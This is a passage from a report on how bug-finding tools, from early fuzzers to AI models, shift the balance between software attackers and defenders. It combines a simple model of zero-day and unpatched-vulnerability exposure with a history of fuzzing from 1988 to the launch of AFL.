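# Short-run and long-run effects of new bug-finding tools on attackers and defenders: from fuzzing to AI

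## What it means for an attacker's advantage to be temporary or lasting

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner forbids, such as handing over private files or running a stranger's commands. Attackers look for vulnerabilities to exploit, while defenders (the software's makers, hired testers and independent researchers) look for them so that someone can fix them. Both sides use largely the same tools. Before AI, the main automatic tool was fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. AI models can now also find vulnerabilities by reading and testing code.

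When a new bug-finding tool first appears, released software contains many old flaws that earlier methods missed, and the side that gets the tool first can find them. Once both sides use the tool routinely and most of the old flaws are gone, the advantage depends on how fast each side finds new ones. Any advantage attackers had in the first period may or may not last into the second.

Forecasts of AI's effect on attackers and defenders often differ between the short term and the long term. The US National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it could shift the balance towards defenders in the longer term, if investment and coordination continue. Simmons, in *AI & Security*, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that attackers could come out ahead in the short term if laboratories release their models carelessly.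 To check such forecasts, one must decide how long the short term is and what counts as being ahead. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that people have measured the balance by money spent, damage done, political leverage and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible, and would rather ask how a technology shifts the balance than who is winning. The discussion below uses a narrow measure, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers can use at a given moment, because it can be tracked over time.

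### The life of one bug

Suppose a company makes a photo viewer, and in March 2020 one of its programmers adds support for an old image format. Each file in that format includes the picture's width, but the new code doesn't check it against the amount of data that follows. Ordinary pictures open normally, but one with a false width makes the program overwrite memory it should leave alone. The company releases the new version in June, and the bug joins the latent stock, which is the set of unfixed vulnerabilities in released software.

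A flaw can stay in code for years. In early 2026, Google's Chrome team searched the browser's code with the company's Gemini models and found a flaw more than 13 years old. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser could have used the flaw to read files on the user's computer.

In January 2026, an attacker notices the photo viewer's mistake and spends some weeks writing an exploit, which is working code or input that uses a vulnerability. This exploit is a picture that gives the attacker control of any computer on which someone opens it. The vulnerability is at this point a zero-day, meaning that no fix is publicly available, so installing every update does not protect users from it.

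People use "zero-day" in several other senses. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, lists three competing definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack. Most of the differences concern the order of events. Under one definition, an exploit is a zero-day only if it comes out before the software's maker knows of the flaw. If a researcher had warned the photo company in December, the January exploit would not qualify, even though users would still have had no patch to install. Counts also depend on the definition. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) includes only vulnerabilities that someone exploited before a patch was public. It counts 90 for 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that Google's threat analysts had seen over the previous four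 years. That figure excludes zero-days that attackers hold in reserve or use without anyone noticing.

In March a tester at the company runs a fuzzer on the image code and traces a crash to the same mistake. When two parties independently find the same vulnerability, it is called rediscovery. Unless a victim catches an attack in progress, rediscovery is the main way an attacker loses a zero-day. If the tester had found a different bug, the photo viewer would have become a little safer, but this attacker would have kept the zero-day.

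The company writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and publishes it on 20 March. The vulnerability is now an N-day, meaning its fix is public but not installed everywhere. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines. During that time the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what the company changed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that disclosing a flaw and releasing its patch both raised the frequency of attacks in the short run. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

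For software developed in the open, the gap has two parts. The first is the time between the corrected source code becoming visible and the corrected program shipping. Ressler (2023), in *Mind the patch gap*, a note to Chrome's developers, uses "patch gap" for this part alone. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report a median of 19 days for the Firefox patches they examined, which they call fast by industry standards. The second part is the time from release to installation. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a reboot on day 11. Chrome's makers need one or two days to assess, fix, test and release an update, which then sits on the user's disk until the user restarts the browser.

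Most organisations are much slower than that. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of Verizon's 2026 data breach report, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some machines never receive the fix, because the maker has gone out of business or dropped the product, or because the owner has chosen not to update the machine. CERT/CC calls a flaw that is never patched a "forever day".

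With real bugs, events do not always happen in the same order as in the photo viewer example. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counted 106 vulnerabilities in packages for Maven, a system for distributing Java code, whose fixes were released only after the US government's public database had announced the vulnerabilities. For other packages, the maintainers fixed the flaw silently and released the new version before any announcement, so users had no particular reason to update quickly.

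### Transient and steady state

The photo viewer's users faced a zero-day until 20 March and an N-day afterwards. A new bug-finding tool changes both dangers for thousands of bugs at once. The transient is the period after the tool appears and before attackers and defenders have both adapted to it. The steady state is the balance between them once both use the tool routinely and defenders have cleared the backlog of bugs it revealed.

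People who call an advantage "temporary" tend to combine three questions: who gains first, how high the danger peaks, and where it settles. For example, attackers may get a tool first and do a great deal of harm with it, yet still end up with fewer zero-days than before anyone had it. If defenders get it first, they may avoid a high peak but be no better off in the long run than they were before. Since 2002, researchers have published mathematical models of whether finding more bugs helps defenders, but a much simpler model is enough to separate the three questions.

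The model that follows is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are round ones that nobody has fitted to data. Suppose that a new tool makes $U$ old bugs findable, all on the same day. Defenders find and fix each remaining bug at a rate $d$ per month, and attackers find each one at a rate $a$. A rate of 0.5 means that on any given day a bug has about one chance in sixty of turning up, so that a typical search takes two months to reach it. After $t$ months the chance that defenders have not yet fixed a particular bug is $e^{-dt}$, and the chance that attackers have found it is $1 - e^{-at}$. If the two searches are independent, the number of usable bugs in attackers' hands is

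$$K(t) = U e^{-dt}\left(1 - e^{-at}\right).$$

$K$ is zero at the start because attackers have found nothing yet. It rises as they search and falls as defenders remove the remaining bugs. With $U$ = 1,000 and $a = d$ = 0.5, $K$ peaks at 250 after 1.4 months and falls to 20 almost eight months after the start.

If both sides double their speed, the peak is still 250, because its height depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but it arrives after 0.7 months and the whole episode lasts half as long. A tool that speeds up both sides equally therefore shortens the episode without lowering its peak. To lower the peak, defenders have to be faster than attackers. If defenders work at a rate of 1 while attackers stay at 0.5, the peak drops to 148.

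A head start matters far more than any of this. If attackers have the tool alone for six months, they hold about 950 of the 1,000 bugs on the day defenders begin. If defenders get the six-month head start instead, about 50 bugs remain when attackers begin, and the number attackers hold later peaks at about 12. The first peak is nearly eighty times the second, although the tool, the bugs and the eventual speeds are the same.

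So far the model contains only old bugs, and in the end $K$ goes to zero. Programmers, however, keep writing new ones. Let $b$ new vulnerabilities enter released software each month. Once the old stock is gone, the number in attackers' hands settles at

$$K^* = \frac{ab}{d(a+d)}.$$

$K^*$ is the number of bugs unfixed at any time, $b/d$, multiplied by the share of them that attackers know, $a/(a+d)$. With $b$ = 20 and both rates at 0.5, there are 40 unfixed bugs and attackers know half of them, so $K^*$ is 20. If both rates double, attackers still know half, but each bug survives for half as long, so $K^*$ falls to 10. Defenders' speed matters more here than attackers' speed. Doubling only the defenders' rate lowers $K^*$ from 20 to about 7, while doubling only the attackers' rate raises it to about 27. Further increases in the attackers' rate cannot raise it above 40, because there are only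 40 unfixed bugs to know.

| Who has the tool | Peak of old bugs held | Month of the peak | Total exposure to old bugs (bug-months) | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the start, rates of 0.5 | 250 | 1.4 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Both from the start, rates of 1 | 250 | 0.7 | 500 | 10 |
| Attackers alone for six months, then both at 0.5 | 950 | 6 | 6,050 | 20 |
| Defenders alone for six months, then both at 0.5 | 12 | 7.4 | 50 | 20 |

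A bug-month is one usable bug in attackers' hands for one month. Three of the four rows end at the same steady state, but they peak at 12, 250 and 950 before reaching it. Readers can infer almost nothing about how bad the transition will be from where the balance settles, or vice versa.

The steady state halves only if $b$ stays constant. AI also writes code, and more code probably brings more bugs. If $b$ doubles along with the two search rates, $K^*$ returns to 20. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, obtain the same result from a different model, in which open vulnerabilities wait in a queue until someone patches or exploits them. When they multiplied the rates of bug arrival, attack and defence by four, the number of open vulnerabilities did not change, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because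 vulnerabilities entered and left the queue four times as fast.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

$K$ counts only zero-days, so N-days need a separate calculation. In the steady state, defenders publish fixes as fast as new bugs arrive, so the number of fixes missing from an average machine is $b$ times the mean installation time. With 20 new bugs a month, the average machine lacks 20 fixes if the mean is one month and 40 if it is two. This number does not depend on $a$ or $d$, so better bug-finding does not reduce the N-day problem in the steady state.

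Better searching makes the N-day problem worse during the transient period. In the earlier example of 1,000 old bugs, with a mean installation time of one month, the average machine is missing 250 of the fixes at the worst point if defenders search at the slower speed of 0.5. If they search twice as fast, it is missing 368, because the same 1,000 fixes come out in a shorter time and users install them no faster.

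A similar pattern appeared before AI tools had any large effect. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's report. The records track vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and count each affected machine as one instance. Over four years, the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw rose from 31 million to 184 million, even though organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year. Qualys sells tools for this work, and part of the growth may come from its watching more machines. Still, the product of $b$ and installation time describes this situation, in which a rising flow of fixes passes through a process of roughly constant speed.

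In the same records, about 9% of instances form a long tail with no prospect of closure in the near future. The mean is the right quantity because it accounts for this tail, which a median hides. It is also awkward, because it has no finite value if some machines never install any fixes. Each such machine accumulates missing fixes until somebody retires it.

### When the next tool arrives before things settle

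A steady state is only worth waiting for if conditions stay the same long enough to reach it. If a better tool arrives each year and makes another 1,000 old bugs findable, then with both rates at 0.5, each wave adds 1,000 bug-months, or an average of about 83 extra bugs in attackers' hands over the year. The steady state contributes another 20, so attackers hold about 103 bugs on average, and four fifths of that comes from transients, each of which is temporary. By the end of each year, attackers hold only two or three of the old bugs, so an observer who checked only in December would conclude each time that the problem had passed.

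"Temporary" is most misleading in this case. Whether the case describes AI depends on how many old bugs each new generation of models can still find, which has to be learned from evidence and can't be derived from the formula.

### What the model leaves out

The model puts no limit on how many bugs defenders can fix at once. On the first day they fix bugs at a rate of 500 a month, which no real team could sustain. If they can fix only 100 a month, the peak rises from 250 to about 540 and comes after three months. That capacity is still five times what the 20 new bugs a month require, so a team that copes easily in ordinary times can fail badly before the system reaches a steady state. If new bugs arrive as fast as the team can fix them, or faster, the backlog grows without limit.

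*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models that kind of bottleneck and another feature missing here, which is that attackers attract other attackers. In the model, the number of attackers drawn to an unfixed bug grows at some net rate, and the expected number of exploits per bug is finite only if that growth is slower than both defenders' discovery and their spare repair capacity. In the baseline, the rates are 0.15 for growth, 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for repair, which gives 34 expected exploits per bug. Doubling both attackers' and defenders' abilities raises growth to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.50, so the expected number becomes infinite.

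This result depends on how the model speeds up attackers. Attackers leave once they have exploited a bug, and Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which new attackers arrive but hold the rate of leaving fixed. Net growth therefore rises almost fourfold in what they describe as an equal speed-up. If they had doubled the rate of leaving too, growth would have been 0.30, below both defensive rates, and the expectation would have stayed finite. The lesson about bottlenecks is safer. Defenders who find bugs faster gain little if they cannot also repair them faster, and faster repair gains them little without faster discovery.

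Constant rates are also a simplification. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, assumes that AI will clear out the obvious bugs first. Both $a$ and $d$ would then fall as the stock shrinks, and the end of the transient would last longer than the formula gives. Attackers also decide how hard to search. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. The attacker stops searching once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates passes a threshold, which is higher for more valuable targets and lower when attacks cost more. Below the threshold, an attacker may at first respond to a better defence by searching harder.

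The model also treats all bugs as equal, but some attacks need several vulnerabilities, as Murphy and Stone note, and most vulnerabilities are never used in an attack. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin compares about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with around 240 that CISA added that year to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Chauvin attributes the difference mostly to attackers' lack of time. If that is right, a tool that saves them time could considerably increase the harm without changing $K$.

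Fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities. If one in ten does, the steady state rises only from 20 to about 22, but fixing a backlog of 1,000 bugs creates about 111 more.

This result depends most on the assumption that attackers and defenders find bugs independently. Chauvin observes that attackers deliberately search parts of a program that defenders are known not to fuzz, and that public coverage reports help them choose where to look. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 old bugs lie in code that defenders never search. Attackers find nearly all of these within a year and keep them, along with any new bugs they find in the same code. The steady state of 20 then applies only to the rest of the software. Chauvin thinks that two parties who point the same AI model at the same code would probably find many of the same bugs. That overlap would favour defenders, because each fix would be more likely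 to remove a bug an attacker already had.

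## 1988 to 2012: outsiders use fuzzers first and software makers follow

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin gave the graduate students in an operating systems class a list of possible projects. The first was to test programs with random input. The idea came from a storm during which one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He was used to this noise, but was surprised that it crashed programs, including several basic parts of the Unix operating system.

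*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the experiment that followed. The team used their program, fuzz, to feed streams of random characters to 88 utilities, the standard small programs for jobs such as editing text and compiling code. Most streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long. Some contained only printable characters and others also included control characters, and the team tried both kinds with and without the null character, a byte whose value is zero. Text editors and other interactive programs expect a person at a terminal, so a helper program sent them the characters as if someone were typing.

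A utility failed if it crashed or if it hung, usually in an endless loop. Nobody checked whether the other programs' output was correct. This crude standard is why fuzzing needs so little labour, since a script can detect a crash. Judging whether a document formatter correctly handled 100,000 random characters would require someone who knows what it ought to do with them.

Between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed on each of the six versions of Unix that the team tested widely. IBM's version had gone through commercial product testing but did hardly better than the rest, with 12 of 49 programs failing. Many of the causes were ordinary mistakes, such as reading a line of input into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits.

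The paper was about reliability, and many of these crashes were probably not vulnerabilities. A crash matters for security when a stranger can supply the input. Someone who crashes their own text editor by typing garbage into it gains nothing. The team saw the connection to security because one of their bugs came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited.

### Five years later, many of the same bugs

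The team expected a second round to be harder. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) tested more than 80 utilities on nine versions of Unix, using both old and new random streams. The failure rate had dropped from 33% to 18% on Hewlett-Packard's version and from 24% to 20% on IBM's. For Sun's version, *Fuzz Revisited* reports a drop from 29% (22 failures in 77 programs) to 23%, but the original paper, which counts a slightly different set of programs, gives 25% (21 in 83) as the earlier rate, so the improvement may have been very small.

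About 40% of the bugs from the first study were still there in exactly the same form. The makers could have learned of them for free, because the team had put the fuzzer, the random streams that caused the crashes and the line numbers of the faulty code on a public server, which recorded more than 2,000 downloads. The seven commercial systems had an average failure rate of 23%, against 9% for Linux and 6% for the GNU utilities, which were both free. Network services, which strangers could reach directly, did better, and the team couldn't crash any of those it tested. When Miller (2020) and two colleagues repeated the test on ordinary utilities, 9 of 74 on Linux still failed.

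The 1995 result makes it harder to say who gets a head start. Anyone with an internet connection could get the tool from about 1990, yet at least some of the companies with the most reason to use it seem not to have done so, or not to have acted on the results. In the model above, a side's search begins when it starts using a tool, which can be years after the tool's release. The download records don't show who the 2,000 downloaders were. Some may have been attackers, though nothing in the study suggests it.

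### Outsiders test network equipment and browsers

The Oulu University Secure Programming Group in Finland applied this kind of testing to security. Its PROTOS project built suites of malformed messages for particular network protocols. One suite covered the first version of SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, which administrators use to monitor and control routers, printers and other network equipment. SNMP Research (2002), a company that sold SNMP software, described the suite as two programs that send thousands of malformed packets. One program generates requests, and the other generates traps, which are alerts that a device sends without receiving a request. Nearly valid messages can get further into a device's code than purely random characters, which would mostly fail the first check that a message is SNMP.

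The group ran the suite against many companies' products and found vulnerabilities in a large number of them. CERT/CC's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SNMPv1 request handling* (12 February 2002) warned that an attacker might knock devices out of service or gain privileged access. The effects varied considerably. SNMP Research found that some of the packets made its software read or write outside its allocated memory, which usually did no harm but crashed the program on a few systems.

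ADTRAN, which made network equipment, told CERT/CC that it was running the Oulu suite on all of its SNMP products. Its early tests showed that an attacker could interrupt service on several of them, but ADTRAN had not found a way for an attacker to gain access. So at least one maker adopted the outsiders' tool at once because of their disclosure. In the model's terms, the Oulu group had the head start and passed it to defenders by reporting what it found.

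By the mid-2000s, researchers were also testing the programs people use to open files. Slides from a 2005 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, list recent flaws in the code that handles JPEG and PNG pictures, Acrobat documents and Word files. According to the slides, such flaws are useful to attackers because people are less wary of opening a picture or a document than of running an unknown program.

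H. D. Moore then fuzzed web browsers, as Barton Miller had fuzzed Unix programs. Moore was a co-founder of Metasploit, an open-source tool for automating the use of exploits, and in March 2006 he wrote a simple program that mangled the code of web pages. According to The Register's *Browser crashers warm to data fuzzing* (2006), he found hundreds of ways to crash Internet Explorer in a few weeks. Moore traced these to more than 50 flaws, and thought that a handful would let an attacker take control of a visitor's computer. Every other browser he tried had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. At a conference in April, he and a student, Matthew Murphy, took less than an hour to write another fuzzer, for the style sheets that control a page's appearance, and it found about a dozen more crashes.

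Microsoft first described these as "stability issues and not security vulnerabilities". Moore thought the browser makers were responding too slowly, and in July he published one bug a day under the name Month of Browser Bugs. He chose examples that showed a problem without directly showing readers how to take over a machine. Schneier (2006), in *A Month of Browser Bugs*, counted 25 bugs in Internet Explorer, two each in Mozilla and Safari, and one each in Opera and Konqueror. He guessed that Moore could have continued at that rate indefinitely. He also warned against ranking the browsers by these numbers, because researchers had probably searched hardest in the most popular one.

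Moore had used five fuzzers, four of which anyone could download, and by his count they had found hundreds of vulnerabilities. The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006) also describes differences among the browser makers. Mozilla fixed the problems in Firefox quickly. Opera 8.5 had failed in ten different ways, but version 9.0 looked solid to Moore. Microsoft replied that many of the published flaws only crashed the browser, and that it had already fixed the more serious ones in a recent update. In August, Moore presented another fuzzer, AxMan, for the add-on components that Internet Explorer exposes to websites, according to eWeek's *ActiveX Fuzzer Runs IE Through Security Mill*.

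### Did early fuzzers help attackers?

People often say that attackers used fuzzers before software makers did. If "attackers" means anyone outside the company that made the software, there is plenty of evidence for this. One university group used fuzzing to find flaws across much of an industry, and one man used it to find more than 50 in the world's most popular browser within weeks. Outsiders could also turn such flaws into working attacks. Pwn2Own is an annual contest in which researchers win money by breaking into fully updated computers. Threatpost's *Respect The Fuzzer* reports that every winning exploit at the 2010 contest used a vulnerability found by fuzzing.

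There is little evidence that criminals and governments used fuzzers to find the bugs they exploited, but they did exploit the kind of bug that fuzzers find. At the start of 2006, a flaw in how Windows handled one type of image file was serious enough that Microsoft released the fix ahead of schedule. In April the company patched an Internet Explorer flaw that a few hundred malicious websites were using. From May onwards, attackers used a series of zero-days in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, typically by emailing a malicious document to people in a chosen organisation. Office files are long, complicated and full of numbers that a program may fail to check, so the programs that read them are very good targets for fuzzing.

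This evidence is all circumstantial, because an exploit looks much the same whether its author found the bug with a fuzzer, by studying the program's code or by buying it from someone else. The public fuzzers show that attackers had the opportunity, and the Office attacks show that someone had found bugs of a type that fuzzing can find, but neither shows that those bugs were found by fuzzing. The lack of direct evidence is also only weak evidence that attackers didn't fuzz, since criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish their methods. Some of them probably did, but the number of their zero-days that came from fuzzing is unknown, as is the attackers' search rate $a$ for these years.

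Moore told The Register that after the first week of July 2006, someone in Russia emailed him to complain that he had published a vulnerability the Russian had been exploiting. The story rests on Moore's word and doesn't include how the Russian had found the flaw. Still, Moore's fuzzing had rediscovered a bug an attacker was using, and the attacker lost a zero-day when Moore published it. Moore was publishing one bug a day, so an attacker already had at least one of the first seven or so. The sample is tiny, and other attackers may have kept quiet, but it suggests that the two sides were searching overlapping sets of bugs.

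Five years later, an anonymous reader made a similar complaint under a blog post in which Google described a large fuzzing campaign. The reader called it unfair competition with independent researchers and added, "You guyz killed couple of my bugs." The reader may well have intended to report or sell the bugs legally. Still, both complaints come from people who lost bugs to someone else's fuzzer, and they are about the closest evidence in this record of how fuzzing affected attackers.

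### Charlie Miller's five lines of Python

By 2010 the large software companies were fuzzing their own products. Charlie Miller, a security consultant (not to be confused with Barton Miller), tested how well they did it by fuzzing four products with five lines of Python. He presented the results that March at CanSecWest, the Vancouver conference that hosts Pwn2Own.

The script did what researchers call dumb fuzzing. It took a valid file, damaged it at random, opened it in the program under test and recorded any crash, without using any information about what the file's contents meant. Accounts differ on how much of the file it changed. A Forbes article describes the script as changing one bit at a time, while a researcher who reused it on Word told the Dailydave mailing list that it corrupted a random number of bytes, up to a tenth of the file's length.

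Miller made up for the script's lack of built-in knowledge by using a large and varied set of starting files that together would exercise most of a program's features. For Adobe Reader, he began with more than 1,500 files and made over three million damaged copies, according to BrainStation's *Babysitting an army of monkeys*, a report from the talk. He had three computers and spent three weeks on each of four products: Adobe Reader and Apple's Preview, which both display PDF documents, and the presentation programs in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice.

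| Product | Distinct crashes | Exploitable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Preview | 220–280 | 20 |
| OpenOffice | 70 | 3 or 4 |
| Adobe Reader | 30–40 | 3 or 4 |
| Microsoft PowerPoint | no figure | 3 or 4 |

The crash counts come from Miller's own summary a few months later in *Crash analysis with BitBlaze* (Miller and Johnson, 2010). The counts of exploitable bugs come from the Forbes article, which MacDailyNews' *Dumb fuzzer to discuss 20 security issues in Apple’s PDF renderer* (2010) quotes at length. Forbes gives a total of 30, while a Computerworld report carried by IT World Canada gives 20 vulnerabilities across all the products. Forbes is probably right, since the four rows add up to about 30 and 20 is also the figure for Preview alone.

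Preview did worst by a wide margin. Five percent of the damaged files crashed it. Apple's Safari browser used the same code to show PDFs, so a user could be attacked just by visiting a web page. Most of the bugs did not work on the iPhone, whose software had less code to attack.

The figures for Preview also show how much work remains after a fuzzer has finished. Crashes occurred at 1,373 different places in the program. Grouping those that seemed to share a cause left 220 to 280 distinct crashes, of which Miller's slides mark more than 60 as "exploitable", apparently a rough rating. He told Forbes that 20 would let him take control, fewer than one in ten of the distinct crashes. Ben Nagy, another researcher, had met the same difficulty in 2009. His fuzzer crashed Microsoft Word 200,000 times, and he had to ask Microsoft for help sorting the crashes. They fell into 61 groups, four of which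 turned out to be exploitable vulnerabilities. Miller and Johnson concluded that the hard part was now deciding which bugs mattered, not finding them.

An attacker needs only one success, but must sort through the crashes to find one of the few that lead to control of the machine, then build an exploit that works reliably. A defender with the source code can skip the sorting and fix every crash, including the harmless ones.

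Miller declined to give the companies his bugs. "We find a bug, they patch it," he said, and then the cycle repeats while the product improves only slightly. He preferred to show them how he had found the bugs, hoping they would repeat the work and do it better. He had expected to find nothing. The companies had teams of security engineers and many machines for fuzzing, and he thought one researcher with three computers should not have been able to beat them.

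Withholding the list was a gamble with users' security. Handing it over would have removed about 30 vulnerabilities from the latent stock. Persuading the makers to fuzz properly would raise $d$, the rate at which they found the other bugs that simple fuzzing could reach, and a lasting rise in $d$ is worth far more than 30 fixes. But the 30 bugs stayed open in the meantime, and bugs found by fuzzing could be exploited. The day before the talk, Miller had used one of his fuzzing finds to break into a MacBook through Safari and win $10,000 at Pwn2Own. He had also considered saying nothing about the details and timing how long the companies took to fix the bugs. That would have measured $d$ directly, but it would have left everyone who used the software at risk during the test.

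### Microsoft's solver and Google's machines

Microsoft had the longest commitment to fuzzing of any large company. By the late 2000s, it required fuzzing as part of its Security Development Lifecycle, the security steps that its product teams had to follow. Many other software makers still did no fuzzing.

The company's researchers also worked on the main weakness of random testing. Godefroid (2020) points out in *Fuzzing* that the mistakes behind vulnerabilities usually appear only in rare, specific circumstances. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a four-byte number in a file equals 1,000. A random four-byte number has one chance in about 4.3 billion of equalling 1,000, so a fuzzer that guesses will almost never reach the faulty code.

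Patrice Godefroid helped to develop SAGE, a Microsoft tool that works out the right value. It runs the program on an ordinary file and records every decision that depends on the file's contents. If the file contains the number 7, the program takes the "not equal to 1,000" branch, and SAGE notes that condition as a constraint. A complete run produces a list of constraints $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n$, which together describe the path the program took. For each position $i$ in the list, SAGE then looks for a file that satisfies

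$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge c_{i-1} \wedge \neg c_i.$$

Such a file should follow the old path as far as decision $i$ and then go the other way. A constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, supplies the numbers. In the example it returns 1,000, and SAGE writes that into a new file. One run can therefore yield many new files, each aimed at a different branch, and SAGE repeats the process on the most promising ones. Recording and solving the constraints takes far longer than opening a damaged file.

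Microsoft reported that SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, which went on sale in 2009. The company usually ran SAGE after its simpler fuzzers, so these were largely bugs that the others had missed. The figure doesn't show how many bugs that was or how many remained. Microsoft used SAGE internally and didn't release it, so the defender had a better fuzzer than outsiders did, unlike in 1990 or 2006.

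Google's advantage was computing power. Its Chrome browser came with Adobe's Flash Player, which played video and animation on web pages, so any flaw in Flash endangered Chrome's users. Google's *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes how the company tested the player. Google collected 20 terabytes of Flash files from its index of the web. It then spent a week on 2,000 processor cores measuring which parts of the player each file reached, and picked about 20,000 files that together reached everything the full collection did. For three more weeks, it used the same cores to run damaged copies of those files in the player and record the crashes.

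The campaign produced about 400 distinct crash signatures. Adobe first narrowed these to 106 security bugs and then, after studying the causes more closely, to about 80 code changes, which it shipped in August 2011. Nobody determined how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Adobe took the defender's shortcut described above and fixed every crash as if it were exploitable.

Four weeks on 2,000 cores is about 150 years of computing on a single core, or nearly two years for each change to the code. Charlie Miller's experiment took at most 36 computer-weeks. The comparison isn't exact, because his computers may have had several cores each and he and Google counted different things. Still, few independent researchers could have paid for the Flash campaign, and none had Google's index of the web. Google was an outsider to Flash, without access to the source code, though it had every reason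 to want the bugs fixed. Adobe had the source code and its own fuzzers, but still needed someone else to find these bugs.

### ClusterFuzz makes fuzzing routine

A campaign like this one removes bugs from a program once. Chrome's developers change their browser every day, and each change can add new bugs. At the end of 2011, their ClusterFuzz system, which kept testing the latest working version of the browser, came fully online. According to Chromium Blog's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012), it ran about 6,000 copies of Chrome at once on several hundred virtual machines and completed about 50 million test cases a day. That is about three million test cases, the number of files in Charlie Miller's Reader test, every hour and a half.

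The team also automated the sorting of results, which nobody could have done by hand. They ran Chrome with AddressSanitizer. A sanitizer is a compiler feature that stops a program at the moment it misuses memory. Without one, a program may keep running after the mistake and crash somewhere unrelated, or not crash at all. ClusterFuzz then cut each test file down to the few pieces that caused the failure, identified the range of code changes that had introduced the bug, and later checked that the fix worked. Nagy and Miller had spent their time on these tasks.

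By late April 2012, after about four months of full operation, ClusterFuzz had found 95 vulnerabilities. The developers fixed 44 of them before they could reach a stable release, the version that ordinary users run. In the earlier model, these bugs never count towards $b$, the flow of new vulnerabilities into released software. Attackers therefore can't hold them as zero-days against ordinary users, and no one has to install patches for them. Most of the others had presumably reached users already and belonged to the old stock. As that stock shrank, the share of bugs that ClusterFuzz caught before release should rise, and Chrome's team predicted this too.

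Testing each version before release is a larger change than a faster search, because it gives the software maker a new head start over attackers every time the code changes. Otherwise, a head start usually depends on who hears of a tool first. The 95 bugs that ClusterFuzz found can't show how complete this protection was, because the count leaves out any bugs it could not reach.

### How long the makers took to catch up

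There is no single delay between outsiders and makers, since different kinds of software went through the change at different times.

| Software | Outsiders' fuzzing | Makers' fuzzing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix utilities | about 1990 | little sign of it by 1995 | over 5 years |
| SNMP equipment | 2002 | 2002, at ADTRAN, with the outsiders' tests | under a year |
| File formats in Windows | by 2005 | by 2009 at the latest | up to about 4 years |
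| Browsers | March 2006 | end of 2011, for Chrome | nearly 6 years |

The delay is best documented for browsers, where nearly six years is an upper estimate. Google had already found hundreds of bugs in its own code by fuzzing before August 2011, and Chrome had existed only since 2008. The SNMP figure understates the delay, because running someone else's test suite after a public warning is not routine use. For the companies that moved first, four to six years is a more reasonable figure than the 23 years between Barton Miller's class in 1988 and ClusterFuzz, because for much of that time few people thought of fuzzing as a way to find vulnerabilities.

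Apple, Adobe and Microsoft all had fuzzers in 2010, but Charlie Miller used three computers to find bugs they had missed. His results suggest that a software maker can adopt a tool years before it searches as well as a capable outsider does, so the date of adoption shows only when the maker began to catch up.

In the model, a lead of several years would have given attackers practically every bug the tool could find, but only if they searched at the model's pace throughout. The record for these years doesn't show whether they did. It does show that, for years, anyone who tried could have found the bugs. Most software makers could not have copied what Google did in 2012, because it took hundreds of virtual machines and a team to run them. They had to wait for AFL and OSS-Fuzz to make good fuzzing free.

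## 2013 to 2017: coverage-guided fuzzing becomes a free, continuous service

By 2012, Microsoft had a fuzzer that could work out how to reach new code, and Google had enough machines to run millions of tests an hour, but volunteers who maintained free libraries had neither. Michal Zalewski of Google's security team narrowed this gap with a free program called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). Zalewski (2014) announced it in *(kind of) new tool*, a post to a security mailing list on 7 August 2014. By then AFL had found flaws in image-handling code, some of which had 2013 catalogue numbers.

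AFL is a coverage-guided fuzzer, which means it keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutates them further. It measures coverage after every run, whereas Google's earlier Flash campaign measured it once, to choose its starting files.

### How AFL uses feedback

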